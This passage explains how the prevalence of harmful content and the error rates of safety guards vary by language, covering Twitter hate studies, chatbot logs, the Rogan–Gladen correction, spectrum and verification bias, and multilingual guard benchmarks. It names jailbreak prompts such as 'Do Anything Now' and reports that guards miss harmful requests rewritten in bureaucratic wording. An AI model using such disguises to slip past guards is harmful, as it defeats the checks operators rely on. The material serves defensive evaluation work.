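Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, used a copy of all 375 million public tweets from 24 hours in September 2022, captured about ten minutes after posting. They drew 30,000 original tweets at random in each of eight languages. Three native or near-native speakers labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label counted. A tweet counted as hateful if it attacked, or incited violence against, a group that Twitter's rules protected, such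 as one defined by race, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Other insults and profanity counted as offensive. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful.

The annotators also checked a third of each sample, or 10,000 tweets per language, for adult content. The intervals below are calculated from the counts of hateful tweets.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Hateful share | 95% interval | Adult content share |
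|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.52–0.70% | 0.37% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.43–0.59% | 5.45% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.27–0.39% | 1.48% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.20–0.32% | 1.85% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.20–0.31% | 0.73% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.15–0.25% | 0.96% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.09–0.17% | 0.57% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.08–0.15% | 1.28% |

Hate was nearly six times as common in the French tweets as in the Portuguese ones. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent in both languages would have a precision of about 10 percent on the French tweets and 2 percent on the Portuguese ones. Differences between languages next to each other in the table are less certain, because the intervals for French and Turkish overlap, as do those for Arabic, German and English.

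An average over all languages is a poor substitute for these figures. The average is 0.29 percent if each language has equal weight and 0.23 percent if each tweet does. The second figure is lower because English has by far the most tweets and relatively little hate. An operator who applied 0.23 percent to French would underestimate the prevalence by more than half.

Prevalence also varies within a language. Tonneau and colleagues drew further samples from four countries where English was the main language on Twitter. Hateful tweets made up 0.56 percent of the Indian sample and 0.17 percent of the American one. These samples are less representative than the language samples because the researchers could locate only about a quarter of users.

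The figures come from a single day and cover only text. They also depend on a judgement that people find difficult. The annotators agreed moderately, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish, so the labels behind the Spanish figure were less consistent than those behind the Turkish one.

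### How the definition changes the ranking

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day's tweets, used 20,000 tweets for each of the same eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful, compared with 0.29 percent in the 2026 study. The table shows the groups for which the earlier paper gives a figure.

| Group | HateDay (2024) | 2026 study |
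|---|---|---|
| German | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| English | 0.4% | 0.19% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% |

The main difference is whether attacks on people for their political allegiance count as hate. They do in HateDay, which gives the example of a German tweet that calls the Greens vermin. The 2026 study's list of protected groups leaves out political groups, so the same tweet would probably count as only offensive there. Political hate made up 66 percent of all hate in HateDay's German sample. Without it, the German figure falls from 1.0 to about 0.34 percent, close to the 2026 study's 0.25 percent.

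Leaving out politics also changes the ranking, because political hate is much more common in some languages than in others. The annotators found none in Arabic. German was well above the average of the twelve groups in HateDay but slightly below it in the 2026 study. The United States had more than twice Kenya's share of hate in HateDay, but in the 2026 study it had 52 hateful tweets and Kenya had 59, a difference that could easily be chance.

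Politics cannot explain the whole drop, however. Religious hate made up 41 percent of the hate in HateDay's Indian sample, or about 0.7 percent of all the tweets in that sample. The later study found a lower share than that for all kinds of hate in India combined. The first author's review of the hate labels may explain some of the drop.

A wider definition of harmful content can greatly change how languages rank. In the 2026 study, French has the highest share of hateful tweets but the lowest share of adult content. If a platform banned both, the prevalence in French would be about 1.0 percent, the same as in German and higher than only Indonesian. Portuguese would move from last place to fourth, with about 1.4 percent, and Turkish would have by far the highest prevalence, at about 6 percent.

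A ban on all offensive language would have a similar effect. In HateDay, offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Counting both would multiply the French rate by 3.5 and the Portuguese rate by 20, which is enough to make the two rates equal even if hateful tweets alone were nearly six times as common in French as in Portuguese.

Guards also differ in which harms they cover, so a prevalence figure is useful to an operator only if it is based on the same policy as the operator's guard.

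### What chatbot logs show

The largest public logs of chatbot use include automatic labels for harmful content. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about a million conversations in 68 languages from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05 percent of the users' messages.

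*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots chose to share through public links. The same classifier flagged 2.9 percent of the user messages. The rate was 1.3 percent on Perplexity, an AI search engine, and 4.0 percent on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Neither log is a fair sample of chatbot users. The WildChat service ran on Hugging Face, a site popular with software developers, and people shared the link on Reddit. It required no account, and Zhao, Ren and colleagues suspect that this anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. ShareChat probably contains too few harmful requests, since people tend not to publish their most embarrassing or incriminating conversations. The rate for an ordinary chatbot could lie between the two, but it may not, and a chatbot for a bank or a school will have a different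 rate again.

The most detailed comparison between languages is Creo's *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?*, which combines WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations from a public website for trying out language models. OpenAI's classifier had scored each message for 11 kinds of harm. For conversations in 28 languages of European origin, Creo took the highest of the 11 scores for each user message and averaged these within each language.

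The next table sets the averages beside the hate figures from the 2026 Twitter study for the five languages that appear in both.

| Language | Hateful share of tweets | Mean highest harm score of user messages |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.04 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.02 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.04 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.05 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.017 |

English has the highest score of the five in the chatbot logs but the second-lowest share of hate on Twitter. Outside this group, Dutch and Swedish also score 0.05, while Greek scores about 0.005 and Ukrainian 0.006. These scores are averages, so a score of 0.05 does not mean that 5 percent of messages are harmful. It could come from a few messages with scores near 1 or from many with slightly raised scores.

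Some of the averages are also based on few conversations. Catalan scores as high as English, but most of its differences from other languages are not statistically significant. Creo found the clearest differences for Dutch, English, German and Swedish, and lists classifier bias, culture and language structure among the possible causes.

Human labels for chatbot requests are scarcer. The Polish test by Wróbel and colleagues shows only that at least about 2.5 percent of requests were harmful under Bielik Guard's five categories.

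### Why tweets cannot stand in for requests

The Twitter figures are a poor guide to how often chatbots receive harmful requests, even though they come from tweets that people labelled in several languages. A tweet is a public statement to other people, while a chatbot request is usually a private instruction to a machine. Twitter therefore probably has more insults, which are often meant for an audience, and fewer requests for help with fraud, which people have good reason not to make in public.

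The kinds of harm in the logs differ accordingly. Sexual content made up 88.5 percent of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged in WildChat, while the rate for hate was 0.14 percent. WildChat also contains many jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chat model ignore its safety rules, which have no real equivalent on Twitter. An operator can't use the Twitter data to predict which languages will have more harmful requests to a chatbot, though the data do show that prevalence can differ several times over between languages on one platform under one policy.

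### When a classifier does the counting

The alert rate is usually the one figure an operator has for every language, because the guard's log records it. A language can have a higher alert rate because more of its requests are harmful or because the guard raises more false alarms in it. An operator who uses alert rates to compare how often harmful requests occur may therefore mistake the guard's false alarms for harmful requests.

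The share of messages flagged as toxic in the two logs depends heavily on the classifier. Zhao, Ren and colleagues also ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on the same user messages. It flagged 8.12 percent of them and OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05 percent, but only 3.73 percent were flagged by both. The researchers reviewed messages that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic. This suggests that each classifier misses many toxic messages, but the review does not provide a false positive rate for any language.

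In ShareChat, the ranking of chatbots by the share of user messages flagged depends on the classifier. Detoxify flagged 5.6 percent of user messages on Anthropic's Claude, the highest share of the five chatbots. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.7 percent, which placed Claude fourth. The Claude sample is small, and Yan and colleagues warn that its rates are uncertain. Still, the choice of classifier could also change how languages rank.

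Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Their standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction. It starts from the alert rate, A, which is the sum of true and false flags as shares of all requests:

A = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving this for the prevalence gives:

π = (A + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the alert rate minus the false positive rate, which is the alert rate the guard would have if every request were harmless. The denominator is the guard's flag rate on harmful requests minus the same false positive rate. If those two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the alert rate contains no information about prevalence.

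Suppose a guard flags 6 percent of requests in each of two languages. In language A it has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. In language B it misses more but raises fewer false alarms, with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. For 100,000 requests in each language, the correction gives:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 6,000 | 6,000 |
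| True flags | 1,059 | 5,085 |
| False flags | 4,941 | 915 |
| Harmful requests missed | 118 | 3,390 |
| All harmful requests | 1,176 (1.2%) | 8,475 (8.5%) |

Harmful requests are seven times as common in language B, but a dashboard of flags would show no difference. The guard also misses nearly 30 times as many harmful requests in language B.

### Borrowed error rates

The correction requires the guard's sensitivity and specificity in each language, but operators often have good estimates of these only for English. If language A is English and the operator applies the guard's error rates in A to language B, the estimated prevalence in B will be 1.2 percent instead of the true 8.5 percent. Applying the error rates in B to A would overestimate the prevalence in A.

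Sometimes the corrected prevalence is obviously wrong. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9 percent of user messages in ShareChat. With a borrowed sensitivity of 90 percent and specificity of 95 percent, the corrected prevalence is (0.029 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or −2.5 percent. A prevalence cannot be negative, so the borrowed rates must be wrong for this classifier on these messages. A classifier that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless messages, and flags harmful ones more often, would flag at least about 5 percent of any traffic.

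A plausible estimate is more dangerous than an impossible one because it doesn't look wrong. Applying the same borrowed rates to WildChat's 6.05 percent gives a prevalence of 1.2 percent, which has no better basis than the negative estimate.

Small errors in specificity affect the estimate most, because nearly all the requests are harmless. In language A, a specificity of 96 percent instead of 95 would raise the estimated prevalence from 1.2 to 2.3 percent, and a specificity of 94 percent would lower it to zero. Reducing sensitivity by ten points, to 80 percent, would raise the estimate only to 1.3 percent.

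Even a guard's results on a benchmark in the right language may be too imprecise to estimate prevalence. WildGuardTest and its translations each have 945 harmless prompts. If a guard wrongly flags 47 of them, the 95 percent interval for its false positive rate runs from about 3.8 to 6.6 percent. With an alert rate of 6 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent, the estimated prevalence could be anything from zero to 2.6 percent. This calculation also assumes that the guard has the same error rates on live requests as on the benchmark, which is often untrue.

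The alternative is to have people label a random sample of requests in each language, as Tonneau and colleagues did. The labels don't depend on the guard, so its errors cannot bias the count. If people label 3,000 requests and find 30 harmful ones, the estimated prevalence is 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.4 percent. That is enough to distinguish the language from one where 5 percent of requests are harmful. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, the same sample would contain about three harmful requests, which would show only that they are rare.

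### Where real differences come from

If human labels confirm that harmful requests are more common in one language, the difference may have little to do with the language itself. A system can have different kinds of users in each language. For example, early users may be mostly programmers in one country and mostly teenagers in another. The Twitter samples from India and the United States differed threefold even though English was the main language in both. People who misuse a system may also switch to a language in which they expect its guard to be weaker.

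Speakers of different languages may also use the system for different things. Yan and colleagues used a language model to sort user messages by topic and found that 63 percent of messages on Perplexity sought information, compared with 43 percent on Grok. Grok's rate of flagged messages was three times Perplexity's. If speakers of one language mostly use a chatbot for search and speakers of another mostly use it for fiction, their rates of flagged messages could differ as a result.

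Creo offers some evidence against this for European languages. It converted users' opening messages into numerical representations of their meaning and tested whether messages in the same language clustered together. They did not, and Creo concludes that people raise similar subjects whatever their language. But the test covers all messages at once, and in most of these logs harmful requests are at most a few percent of the total, so their share could double in one language without much effect on the overall pattern.

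The rate of harmful requests also depends on what the operator prohibits. Of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged in WildChat, 88.5 percent were sexual, so if an operator allowed adult fiction, the rate would fall from about 6 percent to roughly 0.7 percent. It would fall furthest in the languages whose users ask for the most sexual content, so two operators with the same users could rank the languages differently.

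How common harmful requests appear to be also depends on whether we count messages or users. Narotica, a prompt for sexual stories, is the most frequent jailbreak in WildChat. It appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, about 18 times each, and ranks third by number of users. "Do Anything Now" appears 2,337 times and came from 531 users. In a language with little traffic, a few people who repeat a prompt this often could produce most of the harmful messages.

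Counting harmful conversations instead of harmful messages makes harmful content look rarer in languages where conversations are shorter. In Creo's data, the average conversation has 3.2 messages in Hungarian and 5.7 in Ukrainian. If a random 1 percent of messages in each language were harmful, about 3 percent of Hungarian conversations would contain a harmful message, compared with nearly 6 percent of Ukrainian ones.

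Software also has to identify each message's language, and it makes mistakes with short texts. Creo left out conversations that opened with fewer than five words because the detector had labeled messages such as "Test" as Estonian. Such errors hardly affect English, but they can fill a small language's sample with messages in other languages.

Calculating a guard's precision requires the share of harmful content among the units the guard reads, which for an input guard are usually single messages. An operator who wants to know how many accounts to suspend needs the share of users who send harmful messages, which can be low even in a language where the share of harmful messages is high.

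## Why error rates change with the mix of requests

The calculations so far held a guard's sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat both as stable "for all intents and purposes" and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts. For guard models, both can change substantially with the mix of requests. Bielik Guard's very different results on random Polish prompts and on PolyGuard-PL were one sign of this, although its threshold also differed between the two tests.

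### The spectrum effect in medicine

Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Later researchers called this "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's performance varies between groups of people even when nobody has made a mistake.

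The effect arises because many diseases are a matter of degree. A person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, but every measurement contains some error. Someone with a true value of 7.1 may well get a reading of 6.9, while someone with a true value of 12 almost never will. Most errors therefore occur in people near the cut-off, so a test's error rates depend on how many such people are in the group.

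If a whole population has lower glucose, fewer people have diabetes, and those who do are mostly just above the cut-off, so a test for diabetes misses a larger share of them. Most healthy people are far below the cut-off, so the test wrongly flags a smaller share of them. This is why, according to Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. In their simulations, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30 percent and likelihood ratios varied tenfold. The pattern is less regular in real data. In a review they cite, about one in three of 23 meta-analyses showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

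For example, *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) reanalysed a French cervical screening study of 1,781 women. Each woman had a Pap smear, in which a pathologist looks for abnormal cells under a microscope, and a closer examination that served as the reference. The precision figures below are calculated from the published rates.

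| Setting | Women | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | about 40% |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | about 79% |

A doctor who applied the clinic's error rates to routine screening would expect the smear to miss 7 percent of cases and have a precision of about 12 percent. It actually missed 30 percent, and its precision was about 40 percent. The doctor would have underestimated misses and overestimated false alarms. An operator who puts benchmark error rates into the precision formula could make the same mistake.

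### A real difference or a biased study?

Some of the gap between the two settings came from the study's methods. The pathologists who first read the smears knew each woman's history and why she had come. When two pathologists read the same slides independently and without this information, specificity rose from 60 to 77 percent in the clinic and fell from 94 to 92 percent in screening, which narrowed the gap from 34 points to 15. Elie and Coste attribute the change to bias in the first reading.

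A large gap in detection rates can remain even when researchers use the same methods everywhere. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, studied a microscope test for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in Portugal and Mozambique. The same experienced pathologists examined the samples from both countries, and a DNA test served as the reference. The microscope test detected 96.2 percent of infections in the Portuguese patients and 66.3 percent in the Mozambican patients. Among infections that both tests detected, 5.0 percent were mild in Portugal and 20.6 percent were mild in Mozambique. The detection rates probably differed because more of the Mozambican patients had small numbers of bacteria, which pathologists overlook more easily.

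A study of a test is biased when researchers choose participants who do not represent the people who will take the test. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical test for bacterial throat infections. In one study, which compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent each. In another study, of the general population, its sensitivity is 72 percent and its specificity is 92 percent. If 10 percent of a family doctor's patients with symptoms of a throat infection have a bacterial infection, the test's precision would be 78 percent based on the first study's figures and 50 percent based on the second's.

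Better sampling can fix a biased benchmark without removing a true spectrum effect. If people in one language community mostly disguise their harmful requests and people in another do not, a guard's sensitivity will differ between the two communities, so the operator needs a separate sensitivity estimate for each.

### Blatant and disguised harm

Harmful requests range from open demands to ones that look like office work, and the BabelSafe benchmark contains both kinds. Zhao and colleagues used language models to rewrite its plain harmful queries as professional or bureaucratic inquiries with the same harmful purpose, and to write safe queries in a similar style. The table shows how six guards performed.

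| Guard | Sensitivity, plain | Sensitivity, disguised | False positive rate, plain | False positive rate, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% | 2% |
| Nemotron-8B | 59% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 97% | 6% | 19% |

PolyGuard-Qwen missed a third of the plain harmful queries and nearly four-fifths of the disguised ones. At those rates, it would detect about 62 percent of harmful requests in a language community where people disguised one in ten of them, and 44 percent where they disguised half.

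Five of the six guards flagged fewer of the disguised safe queries than of the plain ones, even though Zhao and colleagues wrote the disguised ones to mention harmful ideas for legitimate reasons, which should have made them harder to recognize as safe. An official tone seems to make most guards less likely to flag any query, safe or harmful. PolyGuard-Qwen's likelihood ratio rises from about 3 on plain queries to about 10 on disguised ones, so its flags would be more precise at any given prevalence. An operator who reviewed only flagged requests would therefore think the guard had improved, even though it missed far more harm.

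The low sensitivities partly reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. GPT-OSS Safeguard and BabelGuard-7B received the relevant rule with each query, while the other guards used their own policies. BabelGuard-7B also had an advantage because Zhao and colleagues had trained it on similar queries. But different policies do not easily explain the drop in sensitivity from plain to disguised queries, because rewriting a query did not change the rule it broke.

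Output guards have a similar problem with harm that begins partway through an answer. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) found that only 2.2 percent of the 144,721 harmful responses in their first training set had any safe text before the harm. A guard trained on such data can do well by judging the user's prompt and ignoring the answer. When they gave their first guard pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it judged only 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on about 106,000 more responses, in which half of the harmful ones began safely.

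The length of harmful answers also affects error rates. A guard that flags an answer only after a long run of suspicious words cannot catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens (words or parts of words). Lenin and colleagues point out that this weakness barely lowers F1 because most test sets contain few such answers.

### Ordinary requests and hard negatives

Harmless requests differ in how closely they resemble harmful ones. Lenin and colleagues give examples of innocent wording that a guard can flag, such as "kill the lights" or "coke" for the drink. Harmless questions about overdoses or security flaws are even harder to classify, because they share their topic with harmful ones.

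A guard's overall false positive rate is an average of its rates on each kind of harmless request, weighted by how common each kind is. If h is the share of harmless requests that are hard negatives, then:

false positive rate = h × rate on hard negatives + (1 − h) × rate on ordinary requests

In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly flagged 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.37 percent) and 22 of 1,000 hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that look harmful (2.20 percent). The combined rate of 1.83 percent (33 of 1,805) applies to a mix in which 55 percent of harmless prompts are hard negatives, because the testers used more of them.

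A guard that is much worse on hard negatives than on ordinary requests can have very different overall error rates in different languages. Suppose the guard from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 90 percent, wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary requests and 21 percent of hard negatives. The next table shows the results for 100,000 requests if 1 percent are harmful.

| Hard negatives among harmless requests | False positive rate | False flags | Precision |
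|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1,980 | 31.3% |
| 20% | 5% | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 50% | 11% | 10,890 | 7.6% |

The guard flags each kind of request at the same rate in all three rows, and the prevalence of harmful content is also the same. A language community of nurses and security engineers could still see more than five times as many false alarms as one that mostly asks for recipes.

Even without hard negatives, the topic of a harmless request affects how often it is wrongly flagged. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a detector called HERALD on seven sets of harmless prompts. The version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly flagged 5.3 percent of general instructions but no coding or maths problems, and averaged 1.2 percent across the seven sets. If 80 percent of harmless requests in one language were code and the rest general instructions, the false positive rate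 would be about 1.1 percent. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 4.2 percent.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much the mix of requests can affect precision. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in the text it reads. One detector used the agent's choice of tools and general behaviour to spot hijacked sessions. At a threshold chosen on training data, it flagged 77.1 percent of attacked sessions, 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless ones and 38.7 percent of hard negatives.

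If 2 percent of sessions were attacks and all the harmless sessions were ordinary, the detector's precision would be 0.117. It would fall by about a third, to 0.076, with the benchmark's mix, in which 27 percent of the harmless sessions are hard negatives, and to 0.039 if all the harmless sessions were hard negatives. With only ordinary harmless sessions, the attack rate would have to fall to about 0.6 percent to reduce precision to 0.039. Real traffic will not consist entirely of hard negatives, and a language model generated these sessions, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

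Operators rarely know the share of hard negatives in a language, but they can tell that a benchmark's false positive rate is too high for live traffic if the alert rate is below it, as with the ShareChat messages. *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* (von Schrottenberg, Toussaint and colleagues, 2024) reports such a mismatch for a screening method for somatic symptom disorder, in which bodily symptoms cause excessive distress. Researchers at a psychosomatic clinic had reported a specificity of 70 percent, which implies that about 30 percent of patients in general practice should test positive even if almost none had the disorder. Only 38 of 420 patients (9 percent) tested positive, so specificity must be much higher in general practice. Von Schrottenberg and colleagues also infer a lower sensitivity, but the 9 percent alone does not prove it, because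 a low enough prevalence would also explain the result.

### Hate speech classifiers on ordinary tweets

HateDay, the sample of tweets from a single day in 2022, shows how far benchmark scores can be from results on representative content. Tonneau and colleagues tested hate speech classifiers and two general language models on HateDay, on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a set of functional tests for known difficulties. They measured average precision, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity as the threshold changes. The mean score was 87.2 percent on HateCheck, 40 percent on the academic datasets and 9.4 percent on HateDay.

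Some of this drop would occur even if the classifiers' error rates stayed the same, because average precision falls with prevalence. A program that scores tweets at random has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, which was 0.7 percent in HateDay. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that the average precision of the agent detector described above falls from 52.3 percent when 10 percent of sessions are attacks to 15.6 percent when 1 percent are. The area under its ROC curve stays at 0.879. Lower prevalence could account for much of the drop from 40 to 9.4 percent.

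The individual errors are better evidence of a spectrum effect. Tonneau and colleagues took the best classifier for each of the 12 languages and countries and looked at the 50 tweets it scored as most hateful. On average, 32.3 percent of these were offensive but not hateful. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking. These classifiers have trouble telling insults and swearing from hate speech because they share many of the same words. Offensive tweets were also more prominent at the top where they were more common relative to hateful ones. The best average precision was 14.5 percent in Portuguese, which had 19 offensive tweets for each hateful one, and 37.7 percent in French, which had 2.5.

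The classifiers also disproportionately missed hate against political groups in 10 of the 12 samples, and hate based on gender in 7. In two-thirds of the samples, political hate was much more common than in the academic datasets for the same language or country. Classifiers did better where the targets of hate in those datasets were closer to the local ones (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant link with performance. With 12 samples, this is only suggestive evidence that matching the local targets matters more than the number of examples.

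The best classifiers averaged 23.1 percent in the five European languages and 9.3 percent in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, but French and Spanish account for most of that gap. The classifiers did no better in English, at 10.1 percent, than in Arabic, at 10.2 percent.

Prevalence does not explain the order either. The best classifier scored 30.9 percent on Nigerian tweets, of which 0.3 percent were hateful, but 19.3 percent on German tweets, of which 1.0 percent were hateful. The Nigerian classifier had an advantage because its developers had trained it on a definition of hate close to HateDay's. All these scores are uncertain because the number of hateful tweets in each sample ranged from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India.

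### Separating the language from the mix

A guard can do worse in one language because it handles that language less well or because the cases in that language are harder. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, isolated the first cause. They tested, on 1,220 labelled actions, 19 guards that check an AI agent's next action. They translated only the user's request, mostly into five languages, and left the agent's history, the proposed action and the label unchanged.

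Nemotron 3.5, a guard with 30 billion parameters, wrongly blocked more harmless actions when the request was in German (up 4.7 percentage points) or Amharic (up 5.0). The smaller Nemotron Nano 9B missed more attacks, with sensitivity falling by 3.1 points in German and 7.4 in Amharic. A third guard, ShieldAgent, raised fewer false alarms in every other language than in English. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed, but Gemini gave the same verdicts even without the request, so its stability is weak evidence of how well it handles languages.

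These shifts are much smaller than PolyGuard-Qwen's 46-point drop in sensitivity on disguised queries. But most of the text the guards read stayed the same, so language may matter more for an input guard that reads only the request.

Guard accuracy also appears to drop on some text written wholly in another language, though the evidence is less clear. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard agreed with human labels on all 50 Korean items but on only 35 of 50 Swahili ones. The 95 percent interval for Swahili is about 56 to 81 percent. The annotators read Korean translations of the responses, so translation errors may account for some of the disagreement.

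Other tests show almost no difference between languages. The models in *IndicGuard* (2026), each trained for one language, have F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.86 on prompts in English and ten Indian languages. In all 13 language settings of BabelSafe, BabelGuard-7B's F1 is between 0.95 and 0.99 on plain queries. It is between 0.62 and 0.68 on responses, which Zhao and colleagues wrote to be borderline. For this guard, the kind of text affects F1 far more than the language does. Zhao and colleagues used the same recipe to create the training and test queries in every language, so the similar scores across languages do not show that the guard would do equally well on what people in each community actually write.

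In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) started from text written by people in Taiwan. Their test set had 665 prompts, a fifth of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 56.4 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the harmless ones. About 69 percent of the 58 harmful prompts it missed used a local form of internet slang, a "gossip" question that sounds casual but carries an insult or a harmful request. One was a question about how many more years it would take for gay people to die out now that they could marry.

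In its strict setting, Qwen3Guard raised 21 false alarms, 18 of them on political topics. For example, it flagged a request to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, which the annotators considered ordinary civic discussion. A community that talks about politics a lot would get more of these false alarms, even if its harmful requests were no more common.

Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard on other prompts from the same collection, which raised its sensitivity to 94.0 percent and cut its false positive rate to 0.2 percent. Neither figure is likely to hold for a Taiwanese chatbot. Of the 669 human-written harmful prompts, 621 were post titles from the gossip section of PTT, a popular bulletin board, and only 48 came from chatbot conversations. Gossip questions may be much rarer among chatbot requests. The harmless prompts came from texts that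 automatic filters had scored as low in toxicity, which probably removed many hard negatives and made specificity look better. The test shows a real local weakness in existing guards, but its selection of prompts biases the error rates.

### What translated test items leave out

Like PolyGuardPrompts, the multilingual test sets in *AprielGuard* (2025) are machine-translated from English. Translating the same items into eight languages gives each language the same mix of requests, which removes the differences in mix that affect error rates in real use.

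Users often write nonstandard words that translators usually avoid. Chu and colleagues cite a Taiwanese Hokkien word for sex that people write with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. Guards trained on standard Mandarin can easily miss it, especially when users mix the two languages in one sentence. Even standard words can change meaning between places. For example, *xífù* usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" elsewhere in the Mandarin-speaking world.

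English test sets also reflect the groups their creators had in mind. Tonneau and colleagues found caste-based hate only in India, and a Hindi translation of American hate speech would probably contain little of it. A translated set is also unlikely to include many harmless everyday questions about Taiwan's relations with China, so it would not reveal Qwen3Guard's false alarms on them.

The correct label can also change. Chu and colleagues note that a prompt about same-sex marriage may need a different label in Singapore than in Taiwan, although people speak Mandarin in both. A translated item keeps its English label, which could be wrong in one of the two places. BabelSafe avoids this by using local rules, but Zhao and colleagues got 157 rules from the Chinese sources and 10 from the Turkish ones. A guard's sensitivity is therefore measured on different sets of prohibited content in Chinese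 and Turkish, so a gap between the two does not purely reflect a difference in skill.

*HaloGuard 1.0* offers some evidence in favour of translated tests. Its smaller model scored an F1 of 86.1 both on PolyGuardPrompts and on the developers' own multilingual test set, which came from a different pool of English prompts. The developers took this as a sign that the score reflects the guard and not how one benchmark was built, and it does suggest that the score doesn't depend on one set of English prompts. But both tests rely on translation from English, so their scores could match even if both tests miss the same slang, local targets and laws.

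Writing items directly in each language solves only part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues kept a BabelSafe item only if at least four of five language models agreed on its label. This filter makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the unclear cases that a guard has to judge in live traffic. Even on the kept items, individual human annotators agreed with the label on 88.1 percent of plain queries and only 72.6 percent of responses.

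## What is missed when only flagged requests are checked

A guard's benchmark error rates may not hold in live traffic, so an operator has to measure its sensitivity on real user requests. That requires labels for the harmful requests the guard missed, and operators seldom have them. Reviewers read flagged requests to decide what to do about each one, but nobody has a routine reason to read the requests the guard let through.

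Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983 and published a method of correcting for it, which *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) explains. In medicine, checking everyone is sometimes impossible. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a scan for cancer that has spread. A doctor can take a tissue sample from a spot the scan shows, but has nowhere to take one if the scan shows nothing. A guard's operator can have someone read any request, so the main obstacles to checking unflagged requests are cost and users' privacy.

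### Why the guard looks too sensitive

Suppose 100,000 requests arrive in one language and 1 percent are harmful. The guard from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, flags 5,850 requests and passes 94,150. Reviewers label every flagged request and a random 1 percent of the passed requests, or about 942. That sample will contain about one of the 100 harmful requests that the guard missed.

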